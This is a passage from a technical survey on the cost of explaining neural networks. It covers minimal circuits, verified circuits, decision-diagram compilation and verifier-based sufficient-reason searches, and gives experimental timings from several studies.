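Equal inputs cancel in pairs, so the whole model computes x₂. A procedure that removes one component at a time can remove v₆ but must then stop, because removing any one of the other five changes the function. Yet v₁ alone computes x₂. The set {v₂, v₄} also computes x₂ and is subset-minimal but not minimum.

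Adolfi and colleagues list the complexity of finding a subset-minimal sufficient circuit of any size as an open problem, both for one input and for all inputs. They prove NP-hardness only when the circuit must also stay within a size limit. Counting the subset-minimal circuits for one input is #P-complete even without such a limit, but this does not rule out a fast way to find one.

One proposed weaker goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which takes polynomial time for one input. This is a sufficient circuit with at least one known neuron whose removal changes the output. The algorithm puts the neurons in some order and considers the networks left after removing the first one, the first two, and so on. The full network gives the right output, and the one with everything removed is assumed to fail. Binary search then finds two networks that differ by one neuron, where the larger one works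 and the smaller one fails. For 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten checks. The circuit may still contain hundreds of unnecessary neurons, and the order of removal affects how many.

Adolfi and colleagues use this result to interpret a popular circuit discovery algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, which removes components one at a time when doing so changes the output little. They argue that the algorithm is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the hard problems. That would fit the mixed results of such algorithms, which sometimes return circuits with unnecessary parts.

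### Circuits with proven guarantees

Hadad and colleagues replace tests on sampled inputs with a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. They consider two guarantees, and both allow the circuit's output to differ from the network's by at most a tolerance δ.

Input robustness covers every input within a small distance of the given ones, with the removed components held at a fixed value such as 0. To check it, the verifier takes the network and the circuit side by side with a shared input and bounds the difference between their outputs. Patching robustness keeps the circuit's input fixed and lets the removed components take any combination of values they can have on inputs in a chosen region.

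If adding components to a circuit never breaks the guarantee, removing components one at a time gives a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components is safe in this way when both guarantees are required together, under two conditions. The region for patching must contain the region for inputs, and combining parts of two possible activation patterns must always give another possible pattern. The second condition is demanding, and the example network fails it because relu(s − 8) can be 7 and relu(8 − s) can be 8, but no input produces both.

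The experiments use image networks from earlier verification studies. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the components are neurons. For CIFAR-10 (photographs), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (images for guiding aircraft on the ground), they are convolutional filters, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image. The table compares circuits for input robustness, and "robust" gives the share of sampling-based circuits that stay within the tolerance on the whole region:

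| Data | Sampling: size | Sampling: time | Sampling: robust | Verified: size | Verified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

Verified circuits are robust by construction. They are only slightly larger than unverified ones, but finding them takes thousands of times as long. Circuits verified for patching robustness range from an average of 5.4 filters for TaxiNet to 65.6 for CIFAR-10, where the search takes about an hour and a half. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

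Blocking sets can be used to bound how far these circuits are from the minimum size. A blocking set is a set of components that shares at least one component with every circuit that meets the guarantees. The size of the smallest set that contains a component from each blocking set found so far is therefore a lower bound on the size of every such circuit. The search in the experiments covers blocking sets of up to three components. In some runs, the circuit found by removing components one at a time is as small as this bound, which proves that no smaller circuit meets the guarantees.

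## Measured cost: compiling networks and running verifiers

Hadad and colleagues timed the search for circuits. For explanations in terms of input features, researchers have measured the computing resources that two designs need. The first converts the whole network into a decision diagram once and then answers any number of queries on the diagram. The second leaves the network as it is and calls a solver for every feature of every decision. The hardness results apply to both designs, so the conversion can be slow and the diagram huge in the first, and individual solver calls can be slow in the second.

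### From a neuron to a decision diagram

Shi, Shih, Darwiche and Choi present the first design in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*. Their networks take yes/no inputs, and every neuron applies a step function that outputs 0 or 1, but the weights can be any real numbers. They first turn each neuron into an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), which is an FBDD whose paths all test the features in the same order.

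One of their examples is a neuron that outputs 1 if 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. The simpler condition A + B − C ≥ 1 gives the same output for all eight combinations of A, B and C. Its diagram tests A, then B, then C, and each node stands for one value of the sum so far. After A and B, the sum is 0, 1 or 2. If it is 0, the neuron outputs 0 whatever C is, and if it is 2, the neuron outputs 1. If it is 1, the output depends on C. Two paths lead to a sum of 1, and the diagram merges them, so it needs one node for A, two for B and one for C.

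For a neuron with n inputs and integer weights, let W be the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. (In this section, W does not mean layer width.) Each level has at most O(W) different sums, so the diagram has O(nW) nodes and the algorithm builds it in O(nW) time. This applies the earlier running-sums idea to a single neuron and stores the result as a diagram.

Real weights first have to be rounded, by multiplying them by a constant and dropping the remaining decimals. With 256 inputs, the weights contribute at most about 6.5 million to nW if they have two digits, and 6.5 billion if they have five. Shi and colleagues tested the effect of precision on ten single neurons that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. One digit was enough for an accuracy of about 97.8%. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits the program ran out of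 memory for all ten neurons. An older algorithm needs no rounding, but the bound on its diagrams is O(2^(n/2)) nodes. For 256 inputs, that is on the order of 2¹²⁸ nodes, far more than any computer can store.

### From neurons to a network

A diagram node that tests X and leads to f₁ or f₀ computes (X ∧ f₁) ∨ (¬X ∧ f₀), so each neuron's diagram is also a small logical circuit. One can join these circuits as the neurons are joined, feeding each layer's outputs into the next. This takes little computation, because the joined circuit is only about as large as its parts combined.

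The joined circuit does not yet make queries fast. Two neurons may read the same pixel, so an AND gate may combine two parts that are each satisfiable but contradict each other, as in x₁ ∧ ¬x₁. The last step therefore compiles the circuit into a sentential decision diagram (SDD), which can be exponentially smaller than an OBDD for the same function. SDDs satisfy two conditions:

- The parts that feed an AND gate have no features in common.
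- Whenever an OR gate outputs 1, exactly one of its inputs is 1.

The first condition makes an AND satisfiable exactly when each of its parts is satisfiable. With both conditions, an algorithm can count the inputs in class 1 by multiplying at AND gates and adding at OR gates, after accounting for features missing from some parts.

To build the SDD, the compiler starts with a trivial diagram for each input and works up through the joined circuit, combining diagrams at each gate. Combining two diagrams of sizes s and t takes O(s · t) time, but the sizes can multiply over successive combinations. For seven diagrams of size 100, the product is already 10¹⁴. The exponential running time that the hardness proofs suggest can therefore appear in this last step, even if each neuron was easy to compile.

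### Diagrams for digit recognition

The networks in the main experiments classify black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. The first layer moves a 3 × 3 filter across the image in steps of two pixels, producing a 7 × 7 grid of outputs. The second layer applies a 2 × 2 filter to this grid, producing a 3 × 3 grid that feeds the output neuron. These networks are much sparser than fully connected ones. The compiler used exact weights, which was feasible because each neuron has few inputs.

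| Digits | Test accuracy | SDD nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 |
| 1 or 2, first training run | 98.18% | 1,298 |
| 1 or 2, second training run | 96.93% | 203 |

The smallest sufficient reason that Shi and colleagues found for one image of a zero consists of three white pixels. They could colour the other 253 pixels to make the image look like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero, because those three pixels were enough to determine its decision.

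A diagram can also answer questions about all inputs together. The average minimum change over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images is 11.77 pixels for the first network that separates ones from twos and 3.62 for the second. On real test images, the averages are 4.47 and 2.61. A solver that handles one image at a time could never work through all 2²⁵⁶. However, Shi and colleagues note that methods based on satisfiability are inherently more scalable than methods that allow counting.

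The two networks for ones and twos have the same layers and connections and differ only in the random seed used in training, but one network's diagram has more than six times as many nodes as the other's. If two architectures were each trained only once, a difference of this size between their diagrams would therefore be weak evidence that the architecture caused it.

Darwiche (2023) writes in *Logic for Explainable AI* that the method made it possible to compile networks with hundreds of inputs. He also describes the complete reason, a formula that summarizes every sufficient reason for a decision. For the input (0,0,0) of the example network, the complete reason is "x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 0", which covers both subset-minimal sufficient reasons, {x₁} and {x₂}. An algorithm can compute the complete reason from an OBDD in linear time. However, the formula can be too complex for a person to read, and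 extracting the shortest sufficient reason from it may still be hard.

### One verifier call per feature

The second design avoids the diagram and finds one subset-minimal sufficient reason at a time. It uses the deletion loop described earlier, which tries to free each feature once. Each time, a verifier checks whether the class could now change, so n features take n verifier calls.

For example, take the network with s = 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 7x₃, the input (0,0,0) and features that can take any value from 0 to 1. Freeing x₁ lets s vary from 0 to 3. Then relu(s − 8) is 0 and relu(8 − s) is at least 5, so the step function receives at most −4½ and the class cannot change. Freeing x₂ as well lets s reach 8 at (1,1,0), which is in class 1, so x₂ must be fixed again. x₃ must also be fixed again after it is freed, because x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 5/7 give s = 8. After three calls, the result is {x₂, x₃}.

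The loop makes n calls whatever the network's depth or width, so the architecture can only affect how long each call takes. In the worst case, each call is a coNP-hard problem. The calls also tend to get harder as the loop proceeds, because more features are free.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, ran this loop on ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. They wrote each network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each hidden neuron has one such variable, which determines whether the neuron is active. Fixing all of these variables leaves an ordinary linear program.

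They also searched for minimum sufficient reasons with a different procedure, which collects counterexamples and always tests a smallest set that contains at least one changed feature from each, so the first set that passes is a minimum one. For the example network with yes/no features and the input (0,0,0), the empty set fails because (1,1,0) gets a different decision. Any sufficient reason must therefore contain x₁ or x₂. The procedure next tests one of the smallest such sets, {x₁}, and the call confirms that it is sufficient. In the worst case, the procedure needs exponentially many calls.

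The table gives averages per decision for some of the datasets. The first four contain medical records and US Congress votes, and the last contains images of two different handwritten digits.

| Data | Features | Subset-minimal: size | Subset-minimal: time | Minimum: size | Minimum: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 4.6 | 0.13 s | 3.5 | 0.25 s |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.4 | 0.06 s | 9.4 | 2.89 s |
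| cleve | 13 | 8.6 | 0.32 s | 7.9 | 5.14 s |
| backache | 32 | 19.3 | 0.85 s | – | not finished |
| MNIST | 784 | 501 | 52.86 s | – | none in 1 hour |

For the backache data, "not finished" means that half an hour was not enough to explain all samples. On the hepatitis data, a minimum reason took almost fifty times as long to compute as a subset-minimal one and was only two features shorter. Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that subset-minimal reasons are the better choice in practice.

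The reasons for the digit images contain almost two thirds of the pixels on average. They depend on the order in which the loop tries the pixels. When the loop started at the top left, it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom, which gives a viewer no useful hint about the digit. When it started with the pixels farthest from the centre, it produced a different, equally correct reason.

### Larger image networks

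Later work makes the calls easier by restricting how far the free features can move. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) requires the class to stay the same only for inputs within a given distance of the original. A sufficient reason therefore guarantees less than under the earlier definition, since a larger change to the free features might still alter the class. Because the definitions differ, these running times can't be compared directly with those from 2018.

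Their method runs the same loop on a reduced network. It merges neurons that behave similarly on the inputs in question and calculates how much error this can cause, so the reduced network gives a range for each class score instead of one number. If the range for the current class lies above all the others, the fixed features are sufficient for the original network too. If the ranges overlap, the result is uncertain, and the method tests a counterexample from the reduced network on the original. If the original also changes its class, the feature must stay fixed. Otherwise the method splits some merged neurons and tries again.

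In a toy network with two classes and three hidden neurons, fixing one feature and merging all three neurons gives output ranges of 4 to 28 for one class and 17 to 59 for the other. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the feature is a sufficient reason for the decision. Merging only two of the neurons narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which is enough to prove it because they no longer overlap.

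| Data | Loop on the original network | Loop with merged neurons |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

These figures are averages over 100 images. Explaining one traffic sign takes about six and a half hours with the ordinary loop and almost three with merging. On MNIST, each call in the ordinary loop takes only about a quarter of a second, so the loop's running time comes in large part from making 784 calls one after another.

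If a time limit stops the loop early, every feature it has not yet tried stays fixed, so the reason is sufficient but may be much larger than necessary. After 100 seconds on MNIST, the ordinary loop still had 409 pixels fixed on average, compared with 204 for the loop with merging.

Faster methods that only sample inputs do not offer the same guarantee. Anchors, a popular one, took about half a second per MNIST image, but Bassan and colleagues found that only 25% of its explanations were sufficient on MNIST and 3% on CIFAR-10.

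Since then, researchers have tried to speed up the loop or replace it. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports speed-ups of up to ten times on small fully connected networks. For larger convolutional networks, it changes the definition of an explanation because verifiers often cannot return a definite answer. Features that the verifier cannot decide about may vary together with those already freed, which produces a hierarchy instead of a single set. This explanation is easier to compute, but its guarantee depends partly on how good the verifier is.

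*FAME* (2026) calls VeriX+, another verifier-based method, the best available compromise between explanation size and running time. It notes that in the earlier VeriX, the order of the features strongly affects both. VeriX+ can also test groups of features by repeatedly halving them, which may give smaller explanations but takes longer. *FAME* does not need an order, because it does not go through the features one by one.

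### Binarized networks and the cost of counting

Solvers can be much faster on BNNs, where each neuron is a simple threshold condition on whole numbers. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) explained BNNs that distinguish two handwritten digits. Finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason took about half a second, and the reasons averaged 19 to 30 pixels, depending on the pair of digits. Ignatiev and colleagues needed 53 seconds for similar images, about a hundred times as long. However, the networks, solvers and computers all differed, and the BNN images had only black and white pixels, so binarizing the networks may account for only part of the gap.

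In the same experiments, Izza and colleagues also looked for sets of pixels with a probabilistic guarantee, meaning that the class stays the same for at least 99% of all ways to fill in the remaining pixels. Each step then has to estimate how many images stay in the class instead of only deciding whether one leaves it. The program they used for this calls a solver repeatedly and gives estimates with a proven margin of error.

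The resulting sets were much smaller, with 9 to 13 pixels on average, but took between 28 and 345 seconds to compute. For zeros and eights, 11 of 100 attempts exceeded the time limit. Allowing one exception in a hundred made the explanations easier to read, but computing them took roughly 60 to 700 times as long. Counting is also harder than checking in theory, although the theory does not predict by what factor.

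### Experiments that vary the architecture

Few of these experiments vary depth or width while keeping everything else the same. Ignatiev and colleagues used three widths but list their times only by dataset. The three networks in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* classify different kinds of images, so differences in their running times could reflect the network, the data or both.

*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of widths. A neuron in a spiking network adds up its inputs over several time steps, outputs 1 when the total reaches a threshold, and then resets the total to 0. With a single time step, it is an ordinary step neuron. All the networks have one hidden layer and take 784 pixels as input, and the deletion loop explains the output at one chosen time step.

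Kar and colleagues first used a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Their formula for a neuron listed the sets of active inputs large enough to reach the threshold, of which there can be exponentially many. They then switched to an SMT solver, which also handles arithmetic and can work with the neuron's input sum directly.

| Hidden neurons | Weights | Digits | SAT | SMT | Pixels in the reason |
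|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0, 1 | 3 | 11.13 h | 192 s | 98 |
| 16 | 0, 1 | 3 | 5.84 h | 483 s | 214 |
| 32 | 0, 1 | 3 | 10.7 h | 491 s | 164 |
| 32 | −1, 0, 1 | 10 | – | 1.0 h | 280 |
| 64 | −1, 0, 1 | 10 | – | 0.78 h | 432 |
| 128 | −1, 0, 1 | 10 | – | 0.27 h | 437 |

Explanation time does not increase steadily with width. In the first group, the SMT time rises between 8 and 16 neurons and then hardly changes, while the SAT time is lowest at 16. In the second group, the widest network is the fastest to explain. The number of time steps may distort the comparison in the first group, since some of the networks with 8 neurons have fewer steps than those with 16 or 32. The second group does not have this problem if all three networks encode the images in the same way.

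The times may fall because the wider networks need more pixels in their explanations. Before the loop can free a pixel, the solver has to prove that no counterexample exists, which often takes longer than finding the one counterexample that makes the loop keep a pixel. The loop freed 347 pixels on average with 128 neurons, compared with 504 with 32 neurons. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require the times of individual solver calls. Chance differences in training could also be responsible, as with Shi and colleagues' two networks for digits.

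Bassan and colleagues vary the number of neurons in another way. They ran the loop on versions of the same trained network that kept a fixed share of its neurons, and measured how many pixels were still in the explanation at the time limit:

| Neurons kept | MNIST, after 100 s | CIFAR-10, after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 507 | 851 |
| 30% | 340 | 687 |
| 50% | 286 | 346 |
| 70% | 326 | 312 |
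| 90% | 373 | 311 |
| all | 409 | 449 |

Merging neurons makes each verifier call faster but widens the error bounds. With very few neurons left, the bounds are so wide that many pixels cannot be freed, while with almost all of them left, the loop gets through fewer pixels in the time available. On MNIST, the best compromise is to keep about half the neurons. This is good evidence that fewer neurons make a verifier call faster, because the trained network, the data and the number of layers stay the same. It does not show that a network trained with half as many neurons would be easier to explain, since that network would compute a different function and have no merging errors.

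There is even less evidence on depth. *BDD4BNN* found no consistent effect of the number of layers. None of the deletion-loop experiments described here compares networks that differ only in their number of hidden layers, so they cannot test the conclusion of Barceló and colleagues about shallow and deep networks. That conclusion also concerns the minimum change, while the loop finds sufficient reasons.

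### What running times and proofs can say about each other

A solver can be fast on one trained network even though the problem is provably hard, but that doesn't guarantee it will be fast on the next. A network with 20 hidden ReLU neurons has up to 2²⁰ patterns of active and inactive neurons, about a million. Solving one linear program per pattern, at a thousand per second, would take more than 17 minutes for a single call. The solver of Ignatiev and colleagues averaged less than a tenth of a second per call on MNIST, so it must have ruled out most patterns without trying them.

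A slow run is equally weak evidence of hardness, because it may reflect the solver or how the problem was encoded. For the spiking networks, switching from SAT to SMT made the search 44 to 209 times faster without changing the networks. In the 2018 experiments on digit images, the SMT solvers found no explanation within an hour, while the mixed-integer solver took less than a minute on average. Both differences are much larger than any effect of width in the same experiments.

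Measurements at a few sizes also cannot show how running time will grow. Suppose the time for a call rises eightfold when the width w goes from 32 to 128. Growth in proportion to w^1.5, which is polynomial, or to 2^(w/32), which is exponential, would produce exactly that increase. At width 1,024, the first formula gives 181 times the time at width 32, and the second gives about two billion times. Only a proof can rule out one of them for all networks, and even a proof of exponential growth in the worst case would not show which formula describes the networks people actually train.
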